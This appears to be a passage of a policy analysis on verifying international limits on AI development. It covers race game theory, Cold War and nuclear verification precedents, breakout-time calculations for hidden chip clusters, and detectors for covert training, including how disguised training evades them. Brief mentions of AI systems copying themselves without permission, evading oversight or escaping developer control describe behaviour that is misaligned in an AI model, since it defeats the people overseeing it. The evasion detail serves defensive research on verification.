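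The paper by Roussel and colleagues has not yet been peer reviewed, and two of its seven authors hold positions at the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a prohibition on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe. But researchers without that affiliation have found much the same dividing line. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND study by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), concludes that countries are more likely to speed up when the benefit of being first exceeds the perceived risks. When the risks are greater, countries may still race, but cooperation becomes more stable. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) likewise finds that adding cumulative risks, such as misuse and misalignment, to a model of the race could create conditions for cooperation.

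A government cannot use any of these models to find out what its rival believes. According to the LessWrong essay, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk have both put the chance of catastrophe at 10% or more, and Xi Jinping recently mentioned the risk of losing control of AI. But company heads do not sign treaties, and a leader who wanted a rival to slow down would have good reason to sound worried.

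### Separating the two dangers

If shared danger makes cheating less attractive, negotiators could try to limit an agreement to dangers both sides share. *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (Wagman, 2026) proposes something like this. Neither country gains if an AI system copies itself without permission or evades oversight, so the two could agree on early warning signs and on which development steps each would slow or pause if those signs appeared. The proposal requires only that cheating be detectable and have bad enough consequences for the cheater that complying is the rational choice.

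Some AI activities are easier to treat this way than others. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of game-theory scenarios for testing AI models, classifies the adoption of safe practices as a stag hunt and capability races as prisoner's dilemmas. In one scenario, a defence minister is negotiating limits on drones that can kill without human confirmation. A country that develops them while its rival holds back gains a decisive edge in the air, so both sides are strongly tempted to cheat even though they fear accidents.

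A single training run can create both dangers, because a system capable enough to escape its developers' control would probably also be valuable to an army or an intelligence agency. Inspectors cannot ban the risk of escape while allowing the military or intelligence use.

How long a lead lasts also matters. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* argues that a state that breaks an agreement restarts the race and loses its own share of the reduction in risk, so it gains less by cheating first. But a government might still risk catastrophe if a short, large-scale breach could win it a decisive advantage before anyone responded. Daley similarly notes that some Cold War nuclear agreements rested partly on both sides accepting that they were roughly equal and could destroy each other, a basis that is missing in a race that might end in a lasting monopoly.

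Frelinger and Mueller (2026) take neither side in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*. They argue that the United States should focus on avoiding strategic disaster whatever course AI takes, by becoming more resilient and preparing to counter an adversary's AI-enabled forces. This would make a flawed agreement easier to accept by lowering V, but it would also make an agreement less necessary by lowering L0.

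### When the danger is too great to punish cheating

A very large shared danger can also undermine an agreement by making it reckless to punish a violation. Gan's main example gives a race a 40% chance of ending in catastrophe. The scenario on which the model is based is more dangerous, with an 80% chance of catastrophe for a race and 2.3% for a 36-month pause. At those odds the leading country would rather wait than race, so its threat to restart the race deters nobody, however good the monitoring is.

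Safety research during the pause gradually makes a later race less deadly, and after about six months the threat to race becomes credible. But both countries also accumulate computing power, which leaves less time to respond to a breakout and increases the monitoring needed to deter one. By about month 10, deterrence requires more monitoring than the countries would accept, so the agreement works for only about four months.

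Lowering the danger does not solve the problem. When Gan reduces the chance that a race ends in catastrophe to 28%, the threat to restart the race is credible from the first day. But avoiding the race is then worth so much less that the countries would pay for adequate monitoring for only a few days. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to about five months. All these figures are illustrative, but they give a reason to doubt that more danger always makes a flawed agreement easier to sustain, even when both sides face the same danger.

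### Danger and verification in past treaties

If governments had usually accepted larger flaws as the danger grew, treaties on the most dangerous weapons would tend to have the weakest verification. Wan, Miars and colleagues, in *Trust but Quantify*, tested the opposite idea, that more dangerous weapons get stronger verification, on 31 agreements in a database at Uppsala University. They gave each agreement a score from 0 to 100 based on six variables:

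- the number of verification mechanisms
- how much access inspectors get
- whether inspectors are independent of the parties
- whether inspections are automatic or a state can delay or refuse them
- provisions for national technical means
- how many phases of a weapon's life the verification covers

The number of mechanisms and the depth of access were given the most weight (2.0 each), followed by automatic inspections and coverage of phases (1.5 each).

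High-risk treaties scored 13.97 points more than low-risk ones on average, but individual scores varied far more than that.

| Agreement | Subject | Score |
|---|---|---|
| START I | long-range nuclear weapons | 58.69 |
| New START | long-range nuclear weapons | 56.84 |
| INF Treaty | intermediate-range missiles | 53.74 |
| Iran nuclear deal (JCPOA) | Iran's nuclear programme | 48.82 |
| Open Skies | observation flights | 36.47 |
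| Biological Weapons Convention | biological weapons | 18.82 |
| Antarctic Treaty | military activity in Antarctica | 17.35 |
| Seabed Treaty | nuclear weapons on the seabed | 13.82 |

START I scored about 40 points more than the Biological Weapons Convention, nearly three times the average gap, although both deal with weapons of mass destruction. Open Skies, which limits no weapons, scored above the high-risk average. Wan and colleagues conclude that the political conditions of the negotiations explain these outliers better than the danger of the weapons does. Washington and Moscow were equally motivated and able to demand rigorous verification from each other, whereas treaties among many states tend to have weaker verification even when the weapons are just as dangerous.

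That explanation fits the three American-Russian treaties well. It fits the Iran deal less well, since several powers negotiated it and the inspections took place only in Iran. A more plausible explanation for that deal is also political but asymmetrical: the powers had enough leverage to insist on inspections.

The gap is weak evidence. The researchers produced the analysis at a two-day research sprint in April 2026, using a small sample and weights they chose themselves. Their online tool lets users change the weights and see how the rankings change. They give no rule for sorting treaties into high-risk and low-risk, and moving a few borderline cases could change the averages considerably.

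The score also measures what a treaty provides for, not the chance of catching a violation. The Antarctic Treaty lets each party's observers go anywhere on the continent at any time, yet it scores only 17. A ban on something that satellites can easily see may need few mechanisms, but if the banned item is easy to hide, violations may go undetected even with the many mechanisms such a ban may need.

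Even a reliable gap would have more than one explanation. Governments may demand better verification when a missed violation would do more harm, as Harack and colleagues suggest. They may also accept more inspection of their own facilities when the danger is greater. Baker expects states to be less willing to accept costly verification for AI than for nuclear weapons as long as they treat AI security as a low priority, but thinks this could change as the risks become more pressing. Higher stakes would then help an agreement by reducing its flaws rather than by making governments more willing to excuse them.

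A sample of signed treaties also leaves out agreements that failed because nobody could verify them. If governments gave up on agreements covering dangerous weapons they could not monitor, the treaties they did sign on dangerous weapons would tend to have good verification.

*What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, a companion study from the same sprint by Wan, Tefera and colleagues, covers 128 agreements signed between 1817 and 2021, nearly 40% of which have no oversight. The most durable verification systems arose when adversaries had everything to lose from undetected cheating and no other way to discover it. States signed 17 agreements with independent verification in the 1990s and none in the 2000s, although nuclear weapons were no less destructive. The study attributes the earlier success to a period when states were highly vulnerable to each other and also trusted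 each other. AI may well make states this vulnerable, but there is no reason to expect it to create trust between them.

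## How large a violation matters and how soon it must be found

Since the 1970s, American governments have judged arms treaties by whether monitoring would reveal a dangerous violation early enough for them to respond, even if smaller breaches might escape notice. In the formula, this standard determines which violations count towards q and which discoveries count towards d. It doesn't specify how large a violation must be to matter or how early it must be found, and people who accept the standard have disagreed widely about both.

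### From "adequate" to "effective" verification

Under Nixon, Ford and Carter, verification counted as adequate if American intelligence would spot, in time for an effective response, any Soviet cheating that created a serious military risk. Nixon used "adequately verifiable" in his instructions to the American delegation at SALT, and in 1977 Congress wrote "adequate verification" into the law governing the US arms control agency. According to SIPRI's chapter on the politics of verification, the House of Representatives had suggested "effective", but the Senate thought "adequate" was less ambiguous.

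Harold Brown, Carter's defence secretary, told the Senate that this put a potential cheat in a "double bind", because cheating small enough to hide would not be worth the political risk, and the United States would see anything larger in time to act. When one senator asked how Mrs Brown would feel about a husband who was "adequately" faithful, Brown said it would depend on the alternative.

The double bind holds only if the largest violation a state can hide is smaller than the smallest one that matters. Suppose monitoring reliably finds any secret force of more than 50 missiles. A state couldn't hide enough missiles to upset the balance if that took 200, but it could if 20 were enough. *Verifying START*, an Arms Control Association article, argued that the superpowers were safely in the first case because their retaliatory forces were so big that only large-scale cheating would have military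 significance.

SIPRI's chapter calls this the "substantive" view. On the rival "legalistic" view, small breaches matter because they show whether a state keeps its word, and because a state that gets away with them may try larger ones. The most suspicious critics observed that the United States had never found anything the Soviets had succeeded in hiding, which is true by definition and would be true under any treaty.

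The Reagan administration replaced "adequate" verification with "effective" verification. Eugene Rostow, its first arms control director, said it would not confine itself to limits that national technical means could check, and that it wanted provisions that made ambiguous situations less likely. But the administration kept the military test. During the INF hearings, Paul Nitze defined effective verification as the ability to detect any militarily significant violation in time to respond and "thereby deny the other side the benefit of the violation" (quoted in Hafemeister 2005, *Presidential Report to the Congress*), a definition Carter's officials could also have given. SIPRI's chapter, written before the INF Treaty, had already concluded that changing the word did not change the problem. The substantive change was that treaties began to include inspections on the other side's soil.

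In 1992 Secretary of State James Baker added that monitoring should reveal patterns of marginal violations that posed no immediate risk. This brought some of the legalistic view into the official standard.

Governments have not applied the standard consistently. *Monitoring, Verification, & Compliance Resolution in US-Russian Arms Control* (Podvig and Woolf, 2019) describes a large radar that the Soviet Union began building near Krasnoyarsk, where the 1972 treaty on missile defences did not allow one. The radar could not have meaningfully helped defend Soviet territory, but the United States pursued the matter for years, until the Soviet Union agreed in 1989 to dismantle it. In 2007 Russia tested the RS-24, a missile that arguably broke START and let Russia deploy hundreds of warheads it could not otherwise have deployed. The United States chose not to object, and the two sides agreed that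 a red-painted box on the missile's container would distinguish it from the older type.

### The INF Treaty: inspecting listed sites

The INF Treaty required the Soviet Union to destroy every missile in the banned range. By Hafemeister's count, the Soviets eliminated 1,846 missiles, which could carry 3,154 warheads, and 825 launchers. Inspectors began in 1988 by checking each side's declared forces. For the first three years, each side could also make up to 20 short-notice visits a year to sites named in the treaty, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. Each side kept a permanent watch outside one missile plant in the other country. The Federation of American Scientists says Soviet inspectors could stop, measure and weigh large vehicles leaving the American plant. American inspectors at the Soviet plant in Votkinsk X-rayed missile containers.

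The treaty gave inspectors no right to search the rest of the Soviet Union, so verification depended on whether the declared stock was complete. American intelligence agencies disagreed about that. The Los Angeles Times reported in *Arms Pact Defenders Fire Back at Helms* that the Defense Intelligence Agency believed the Soviets had about 1,000 SS-20 missiles, while the CIA's estimates were closer to the Soviet figure. The Soviets eventually destroyed 654. If the higher estimate was right, they could have kept about 350, with three warheads each.

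Even so, as Nitze had argued, a militarily significant secret force would have been costly and risky to keep. It would have needed launchers, crews, maintenance and test flights as well as missiles, and each of these would have given satellites and spies another chance to detect it.

The missiles that did turn up were of a different kind, the SS-23. In early 1990 East Germany announced that it was scrapping some of them, and Washington learned that the Soviets had transferred 72 of these banned missiles to East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Bulgaria. That was about 4% of the number the Soviets destroyed. American negotiators had not asked about such transfers, partly because they did not want to discuss the Pershing missiles in West Germany. The other violations were mostly careless, such as leaving two missiles at a base where they should not have been.

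Hafemeister, who had worked on arms treaties for the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, wanted the government to weigh these breaches against what the treaty had achieved. The Senate had required such a comparison, but the report it received in 1993 spent about twenty times as much space on violations of the INF Treaty as on compliance. It assessed the treaty's overall effect on security in a single, favourable sentence.

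A larger gap opened in May 2001, when the treaty's inspections ended, ten years after the last missile was destroyed. The Foreign Service Journal (2020) argues that this left the treaty vulnerable. Podvig and Woolf add that the inspections were designed to confirm that existing missiles had been removed and were poorly suited to checking new ones. The treaty also allowed tests of sea-launched and air-launched missiles at the forbidden ranges, so a long flight from a fixed launcher did not by itself prove a violation. The United States later accused Russia of using such flights to develop a banned missile, the 9M729.

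### START I: gaps accepted in trade

START I set ceilings instead of a ban, allowing each side 6,000 warheads on 1,600 deployed missiles and heavy bombers. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Verification of New START* explains that, because neither side could see inside the other's missiles, the treaty counted each missile as carrying the most warheads its type had carried in tests. To make that rule work, each side had to share its flight-test data. The Federation of American Scientists counts twelve types of inspection and exhibition in the treaty, as well as continuous monitoring at the plants that assembled mobile missiles.

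The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Capability of the United States to Monitor Compliance with the START Treaty* (1992) gives an unusually frank account of what this monitoring would miss.

| What the United States wanted to monitor | Its confidence | Why it accepted the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Deployed bombers and missiles in silos and submarines | Virtually certain | No significant gap |
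| Mobile missiles in storage | Questionable | It gave up monitoring rocket-motor plants in return for concessions on American bombers |
| Warheads actually loaded on some missiles | Less than high | Its military saw little benefit to Russia from cheating |
| Cruise missiles on bombers | Relatively low | They were too slow for a surprise attack, and it wanted flexibility for its own |

The CIA director could not confirm or refute the Soviet figures for mobile missiles in storage, but he judged that there had been no large programme to hide several hundred or more strategic missiles. The Joint Chiefs of Staff said that the kinds of cheating that intelligence officials had imagined would have little military significance, but they declined to say how many hidden missiles would be significant. The committee would have preferred them to name a number, ideally before the intelligence agencies published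 their cheating scenarios.

The committee was right that officials should decide how large a violation matters before they learn what monitoring can miss. Otherwise they can set the threshold just above the largest violation that could go undetected, and any treaty will pass.

The committee also admitted that its confidence rested on the collapse of the Soviet Union. The same gaps would have worried the committee much more if the Soviet Union had still been united, aggressive and militarily effective.

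### Nuclear safeguards: one bomb's worth

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) defines a "significant quantity" as roughly the amount of nuclear material from which someone could make a first bomb, allowing for losses in manufacture. This is 8 kilograms of plutonium, or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. The agency also set timeliness goals based on how long it would take to turn each material into a weapon component. It aims to detect a diversion within one month for fresh plutonium or highly enriched uranium, three months for the same materials in spent fuel, and a year for low-enriched uranium.

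Both numbers have critics. Thomas Cochran and Christopher Paine of the Natural Resources Defense Council argued in the 1990s that a skilled designer could build a weapon with about an eighth of the official quantity. The agency itself estimates that turning plutonium metal into weapon components takes 7 to 10 days, so a one-month detection goal could allow a diverter to finish first.

Even a fixed quantity is hard to detect in a large plant. If a plant handles 8 tonnes of plutonium a year and measures it to within 1%, the uncertainty is 80 kilograms, or ten significant quantities. Because measurement alone is not enough, inspectors also use cameras and seals. Inspectors counting AI chips would have the same problem. In a country with five million chips, a 1% error would be 50,000 chips.

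The 8-kilogram figure would make no sense between the superpowers, because a first bomb changes a country's position far more than a ten-thousandth changes a superpower's. SIPRI's chapter discusses a proposal to end the production of material for nuclear weapons. The proposal's supporters would have called verification adequate if it could detect secret production equal to a tenth of the American stockpile over ten years. That meant tolerating undetected production of up to a tonne of plutonium a year, or 125 significant quantities. Brown warned, however, that a president who called this adequate would probably end up on the front page of the *New York Times*.

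The IAEA's precise goals also applied mainly to facilities that states had declared. Baker's study of nuclear verification and AI finds that the older safeguards system repeatedly missed undeclared facilities, including Iraq's, but that other means exposed the weapons programmes, or governments abandoned them, before any produced a weapon.

### Iran: turning material into time

The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran expressed this quantity as breakout time, which is how long a country would need to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb. The Obama administration estimated that Iran's breakout time was two to three months and that the deal would extend it to at least a year for the first ten years.

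The calculation resembles the one used to set a compute threshold. Enriching enough natural uranium for one bomb takes roughly 5,000 separative work units, the standard measure of enrichment effort. The deal let Iran enrich uranium with 5,060 first-generation centrifuges, each of which did a little under one unit a year, so producing enough for a bomb would take slightly more than a year. Starting with partly enriched uranium would be faster, because the early stages take most of the work, so the deal also reduced Iran's stockpile of low-enriched uranium from about 10 tonnes to 300 kilograms.

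A year was meant to give inspectors time to notice a breakout and governments time to agree on what was happening and stop it. That was a generous margin at the declared enrichment plant at Natanz, which inspectors could visit every day.

The procedure for suspicious sites elsewhere was slower. The IAEA would first ask Iran to explain, and then ask for access. If the two could not agree within 14 days, a commission had seven days to decide what Iran must do, and Iran had three more to do it. The commission had eight members (Iran, the five permanent members of the UN Security Council, Germany and the European Union) and needed five votes, so Iran, Russia and China could not together block a decision. The process could take 24 days from the request for access.

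Energy Secretary Ernest Moniz argued that Iran could not remove every trace of nuclear material in that time. In 2003, inspectors had found particles of enriched uranium at a workshop called Kalaye Electric even after Iran blocked sampling for months while it renovated the building. Critics, including Olli Heinonen, a former head of the IAEA's safeguards department, replied that Iran might be able to clean up a small site, or one where it was working on bomb parts that contained no nuclear material.

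These positions are compatible, because a 24-day delay does little harm if the violation takes a year and leaves uranium on the walls, but may be far too long if the evidence is a few machines that fit in a truck. Critics also complained that breakout time would start to fall after the first decade, as the limits on centrifuges expired.

### A hidden cluster of 10,000 chips

Suppose an AI agreement forbids training runs above 10^26 FLOP, and one state hides a cluster of 10,000 chips that each sustain 4 × 10^14 operations per second. In the earlier example, the same number of these chips took 29 days to perform 10^25 operations, so the cluster's breakout time, the time it needs for a run ten times as large, is about 289 days.

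Suppose also that the other side needs 60 days after its first good evidence to confirm it, confront the violator and get the run stopped. It then has until day 229 to find the cluster, through electricity use, chip sales or an informer. An inspection system that took six months to find it would be good enough.

If better algorithms triple training efficiency, a run of about 3.3 × 10^25 FLOP produces the same capability. The same cluster finishes that run in 96 days, and inspectors would have to find it by day 36. After a second tripling, the run takes 32 days. A 60-day response would then be too slow even if the evidence arrived on the first day, so inspectors would have to find the chips before anyone used them.

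The violator may also be able to start from a permitted model. It could lawfully train one with 9 × 10^25 FLOP, move it to the hidden cluster and add the last 10^25 in 29 days. A large permitted model shortens breakout, as partly enriched uranium does, but the last tenth of the computing would add very little capability. On the legalistic view, the state has broken the agreement on day 29, though on the substantive view the violation matters little until training has continued for months.

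### How fast thresholds lose their meaning

The tripling in this example is close to a common estimate of one year's progress. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the computing needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. The range was 5 to 14 months, or a yearly gain of 1.8-fold to 5.3-fold.

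In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach and colleagues (2025) later tested well-known innovations in small experiments and could account for only a small part of the supposed efficiency gain. Much of the rest came from the switch to the transformer, the design behind modern language models. The transformer's advantage over its predecessor grows with the size of the training run, so efficiency for small models had improved much more slowly than the usual figure implies.

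At the other extreme, Aaron Scher's LessWrong post *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates how quickly the compute needed to match an existing capability falls. Better training data and learning from the outputs of stronger models can contribute to this decline. The estimate is rough and much less established than the other two.

The table shows what each rate would mean for the hidden cluster after one year.

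| Efficiency gain in one year | Days for 10,000 chips to finish | Chips needed to finish in 289 days |
|---|---|---|
| None | 289 | 10,000 |
| 1.8-fold | 160 | 5,500 |
| 3-fold | 96 | 3,300 |
| 5.3-fold | 55 | 1,900 |
| 60-fold | 5 | 170 |

The row that applies depends on the violator. A state copying what leading developers did last year might benefit from something like the catch-up rate, which is still uncertain, but a state trying to build the world's most capable system has nobody to copy. If Gundlach and colleagues are right, a violator confined to a small cluster also gets less than the average benefit from new algorithms.

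Baker suggests updating a compute threshold so that it still covers high-risk development as algorithms improve. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, a limit of 10^26 FLOP would have to fall to about 3.7 × 10^24 after three years to restrict the same capability. If the true gain was 5.3-fold a year, the reduced limit would still be more than five times too high. Each reduction would also bring more companies and universities under the agreement and require inspectors to look for smaller clusters. Negotiators are unlikely to keep up if every change needs unanimous consent.

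Faster chips have a similar effect on limits stated as a number of chips. If each new chip does twice as much work, half as many chips can do the same work. Stating the limit in computing power solves this problem, but it does not account for better algorithms.

### AI has no critical mass

Nobody has agreed on a significant quantity of AI capability. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP, while California's 2025 law on frontier AI sets its threshold at 10^26. These thresholds determine which developers have extra duties, but they are not estimates of how much computing would let one country dominate another or lose control of its own system.

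A bomb requires a minimum amount of plutonium, but an AI training run produces a useful model long before it ends. Developers save copies of a model as they train it, so a violator stopped 80% of the way through a run may keep a model nearly as capable as the one it wanted. Detecting the violation before the run ends is therefore not enough unless the response also secures the saved copies.

Reversing a violation would be very difficult if it involved a forbidden model, because models can be copied quickly. A model with a trillion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, takes up about 2 terabytes at two bytes each, and a connection of 10 gigabits per second can copy it in less than half an hour. When the undeclared SS-23s came to light, there were 72 missiles to account for, and the United States could press for their destruction. Inspectors cannot know how many copies of a forbidden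 model or dataset exist. Deleted files also would not leave anything like the uranium particles found at Kalaye Electric in Iran, so a 24-day wait for access, which the 2015 Iran nuclear deal allowed, would be much more harmful in an AI agreement.

After training ends, the violator would still need computing power to use the model on a large scale, which gives the other side a second chance to limit the harm. If the danger comes from many copies of the model working as researchers or hackers, limits on the chips available for inference could deny the violator much of the benefit. Such limits may not help against a system that escapes its developers' control or needs to succeed only once.

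People would also disagree about how much capability matters, as they did about warheads. Brown's double bind depended on the belief that small advantages were useless when both sides could destroy each other. Someone who thinks a three-month AI lead could become permanent will treat a 96-day run as a grave violation, while someone who expects rivals to catch up within the year may tolerate it.

### What a definition would have to specify

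The phrase "militarily significant" worked for missiles partly because officials knew roughly what a missile could do. A usable definition for AI would have to settle more in advance:

- **The harm.** The parties would have to say whether they fear a military advantage, loss of control or something else, and which tested abilities indicate it.
- **The measurable stand-in.** If this is a number of operations, they need rules for adding up split runs, later fine-tuning and training that builds on an existing model.
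- **The starting point.** Breakout time depends on the chips, models and algorithms that a state already has, so one figure may not suit every party.
- **The moment of violation.** This could be when a state hides the chips, starts the run, passes a certain share of it or saves a usable model.
- **The time allowed.** The limit has to cover both finding the violation and responding to it.
- **Small breaches.** The parties need to decide how many minor violations, over what period, amount to a significant one.
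- **Revision.** Someone has to update the numbers, on a fixed schedule and by a method that one party cannot block.

The size of cluster that matters depends on the time allowed. Suppose monitoring may need 120 days to find a hidden cluster and governments need 60 days to respond. A cluster is then significant if it can finish the forbidden run within 180 days. With the chips in the example and a run of 10^26 FLOP, that takes about 16,000 chips. After one tripling of efficiency it takes about 5,400, and after two about 1,800. An inspection system that reliably finds clusters of 5,000 chips would be adequate at the start and after the first tripling, but not after the second.

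## Flaws in monitoring AI development and how serious each is

To enforce a limit on large training runs, inspectors would have to know where a country's AI chips are and what those chips are doing. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, the RAND study that proposes six layers of verification, splits this into four tasks. Inspectors have to confirm that a declared model came from the computing the state says produced it, check that the model meets the agreement's requirements, account for the computing time in known data centres, and establish that there are no hidden data centres or large scattered collections of chips.

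Most methods help with only one or two of these tasks. For example, a monitor that detects almost every training run on the chip it is attached to does not help with chips that inspectors don't know exist.

### What other states can see from outside

National technical means provide satellite images, electricity data, intercepted communications and reports from agents. This evidence usually supports conclusions about where a large data centre is and roughly how much power it draws. Harack and colleagues think it shows the broad shape of a rival's AI effort and makes false declarations riskier, but reveals little about individual computations.

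Satellites reliably find only large data centres. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, estimate that the threshold is about 10 megawatts, enough to power roughly 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. (An H100 does about as much training work as each chip in the hidden cluster discussed earlier, which needed 289 days for 10^26 FLOP.) In the test behind this estimate, a program that classified satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four below it. The smaller a site is, the more it looks like an ordinary commercial building. The world has somewhere between 335 and 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts, but 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts.

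These figures describe sites that nobody is trying to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that if a state does try, other states cannot rule out a hidden facility with 10,000 to 100,000 chips, although one at the top of that range would be difficult to conceal. A facility with 100,000 chips could finish a run of 10^26 FLOP in 29 days. They acknowledge that their 10-megawatt figure comes from a single open-source analysis and that intelligence agencies may do better. Even so, an agreement that depends on finding clusters of 5,000 chips cannot rely on satellites alone.

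### Counting the chips

In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) recommend tracking chips instead of searching for secret data centres. Inspectors would first locate the chips using declarations, visits and factory records, then monitor them with cameras or location-reporting hardware. The resulting account of which chips exist and where they are can be only as accurate as the starting inventory.

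That inventory would have large gaps. Koopmanschap and Barten use figures from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry. Epoch counts 20.2 million advanced AI chips worldwide. It has located the facilities that house about 15% of them and traced 15.7 million, or 78%, to the companies that own them. It attributes 1.12 million of the other 4.5 million to China without naming the owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace many of the 4.5 million, leaving about a million unaccounted for.

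They treat that million as a rough upper limit on the largest hidden cluster. The limit is very loose, because no single state is likely to hold all the missing chips, and a million H100s in one place would draw about 1,000 megawatts, making the site easy to spot by satellite. But the hidden cluster described earlier would need only a hundredth as many chips.

New chips are much easier to track because their supply chain is narrow, with only three companies making the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need. If all future chips entered the inventory, the million untracked chips would fall from 5% of the world's stock to 2.5% when the stock doubled. But they could still perform as much computation as before, and better algorithms would make that computation more valuable.

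An agreement also has to specify which chips it covers. Harack and colleagues warn that the most powerful consumer graphics processors are nearly as capable as specialised AI chips. Excluding consumer processors would spare inspectors from checking an enormous number of homes and offices, but it would leave some activity uncovered, and that activity could grow.

Suppose a country has a million chips, and monitoring is perfect for 80% of them and non-existent for the rest. The table shows how quickly the unmonitored chips could complete a run of 10^26 FLOP, and how higher coverage would change that time.

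| Share of chips monitored perfectly | Chips left over | Days to finish the run |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 200,000 | 14 |
| 95% | 50,000 | 58 |
| 99% | 10,000 | 289 |

Coverage of 80% is nearly useless for enforcing that threshold. It is much more useful if the aim is to stop a country from pulling far ahead of its rivals, because it limits secret work to a fifth of what the country could otherwise do. A country with only 50,000 chips would have 10,000 unmonitored at 80% coverage, so an agreement needs higher coverage for countries with more chips.

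### Inspectors inside data centres

On-site inspectors can count chips, examine how they are connected, look for tampering and install cameras. They can then say what hardware is present and whether any has left. MIRI's *Summary* of Scher and Thiergart's study compares such visits to START inspections and says they could begin almost immediately, because they need no new technology. But the visits need the host's consent, and inspectors cannot tell what a rack of chips is computing by looking at it.

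Inspection works much better when the rule is that chips must be switched off, because a data centre that draws almost no power cannot be training anything large. Koopmanschap and Barten regard complete shutdown as the reliable last resort when other monitoring leaves doubt. It is also the most disruptive option, since it stops all lawful work.

Spreading training over several sites makes inspection harder because inspectors can no longer ignore small data centres. Scher and Thiergart give 5,000 chips as an example of a site that could contribute to a large run. Twenty such sites would have 100,000 chips. Developers now mostly concentrate their largest runs in a few big data centres, but a ban on such runs would give violators a reason to spread them out. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) adds that software for recognising training becomes less accurate when a run is divided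 among several computing providers.

One remedy is to restrict how much data can enter or leave each group of chips. Scher and Thiergart describe groups of 128 chips with fast connections inside the group and very slow ones to the outside. Each group could still run models that answer users' questions in text, but the groups could not efficiently exchange the much larger volumes of data needed to train a model together. Inspectors would need physical access to the equipment but not access to the developer's code.

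If every site is in the inventory, spreading a run over several of them does not reduce the computing time the country has to explain. The danger is greater with sites outside the inventory, because several that are each too small to matter may together have enough computing power to matter.

### Telling training from ordinary use

Once inspectors know where the chips are, they can ask the operator to account for how the chips' time was used. In what Scher and Thiergart call compute accounting, a data centre records its jobs and inspectors re-run a sample on computers that both sides trust. If the results match the records, the operator can show that too little unexplained chip time remains for a forbidden run.

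The accounts have to be more precise as the number of chips grows. A run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 69 million chip-hours on the chips used in these examples. A data centre with 10,000 of them has 88 million chip-hours a year, so inspectors could leave up to 79% of those hours unexplained and still rule out such a run. With 100,000 chips, they could leave about 8% unexplained. For a country with a million chips, the limit is 0.8%.

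Inspectors could also try to recognise training by its physical effects, such as its pattern of electricity use. Scher and Thiergart thought in 2024 that this would probably be difficult against a determined state. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* noted in April 2026 that power use alone could not distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate simulation, and that no published study gave a false-alarm rate for the method. Several studies published since then have reported false-alarm rates.

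*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) tests software that detects training from nine readings that Nvidia chips already produce, including power, temperature and memory use. Over 1,404 runs on nine types of chip, the software distinguished training from other work with 98.2% accuracy and wrongly flagged 3.06% of the other work. Its accuracy fell to between 43% and 87% on the hardest cases, in which the researchers had disguised the training in ways new to the software. The method also assumes that the readings are genuine, but an operator who controls the machines might falsify them unless secure hardware prevents it.

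An external sensor that belongs to the inspectors avoids that assumption. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, attached a current probe to the power supply of one chip and recorded 17 AI models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. From five seconds of data, their software identified the type of work with 97% accuracy, even for models that were new to it. They also tried four ways of disguising training. The software detected at least 99% of the training hidden by three of them. For the fourth, it detected 48% to 88%, or at least 98% after they added a rule designed for that disguise. The disguises slowed training by 28% to 69%.

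A detector that learns what forbidden work looks like may miss a disguise that nobody has tested. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, instead trained a monitor only on permitted work and had it flag everything else. On one chip, the monitor detected all 188 hidden episodes of training, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

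This design depends on an accurate recording of the permitted work. With one faulty recording, the monitor missed all 188 episodes and raised no alarm on permitted work, so an inspector would have had no sign that anything was wrong. Testing the monitor occasionally with known training exposes only some of these failures.

A false-alarm rate that looks excellent on one chip can produce too many alarms to investigate across thousands. If 10,000 monitors each raised one false alarm every 8.8 hours, inspectors would receive about 27,000 a day. They would have to respond only when many chips raised alarms together. That may be workable, since a large training run occupies thousands of chips at once, but one alarm on one machine is not enough to establish a false-alarm rate.

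A single meter on a data centre's power supply would be simpler to install. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, simulated such a meter and a detector that looks for the regular rhythm of training. The detector caught at least 96% of undisguised runs within five minutes, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. Over the 288 five-minute periods in a day, that rate means about three false alarms at each site. With a whole day's data, the detector caught at least 87% of the best-disguised runs at a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per run.

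In small experiments, this disguise raised the computing needed for the same result by 93% to 267%. If that held for large models, a run that normally takes 289 days would take between 558 and 1,061 days, which would give inspectors much more time to find it. But no measurements from a real data centre support the detection rates, and other equipment with a similar rhythm would also trigger the alarm.

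The same three researchers reached a much less encouraging result in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026). They calculated that in the worst case a power meter could not rule out hidden work equal to 1.16 times the machine's declared capacity. The figure can exceed 1 because some kinds of arithmetic are faster and use less energy than others. In a test on a real chip, they hid work equal to 41% of declared capacity. Further checks and favourable assumptions reduced the worst case to 5.9%, but inspectors cannot yet carry out all of those checks.

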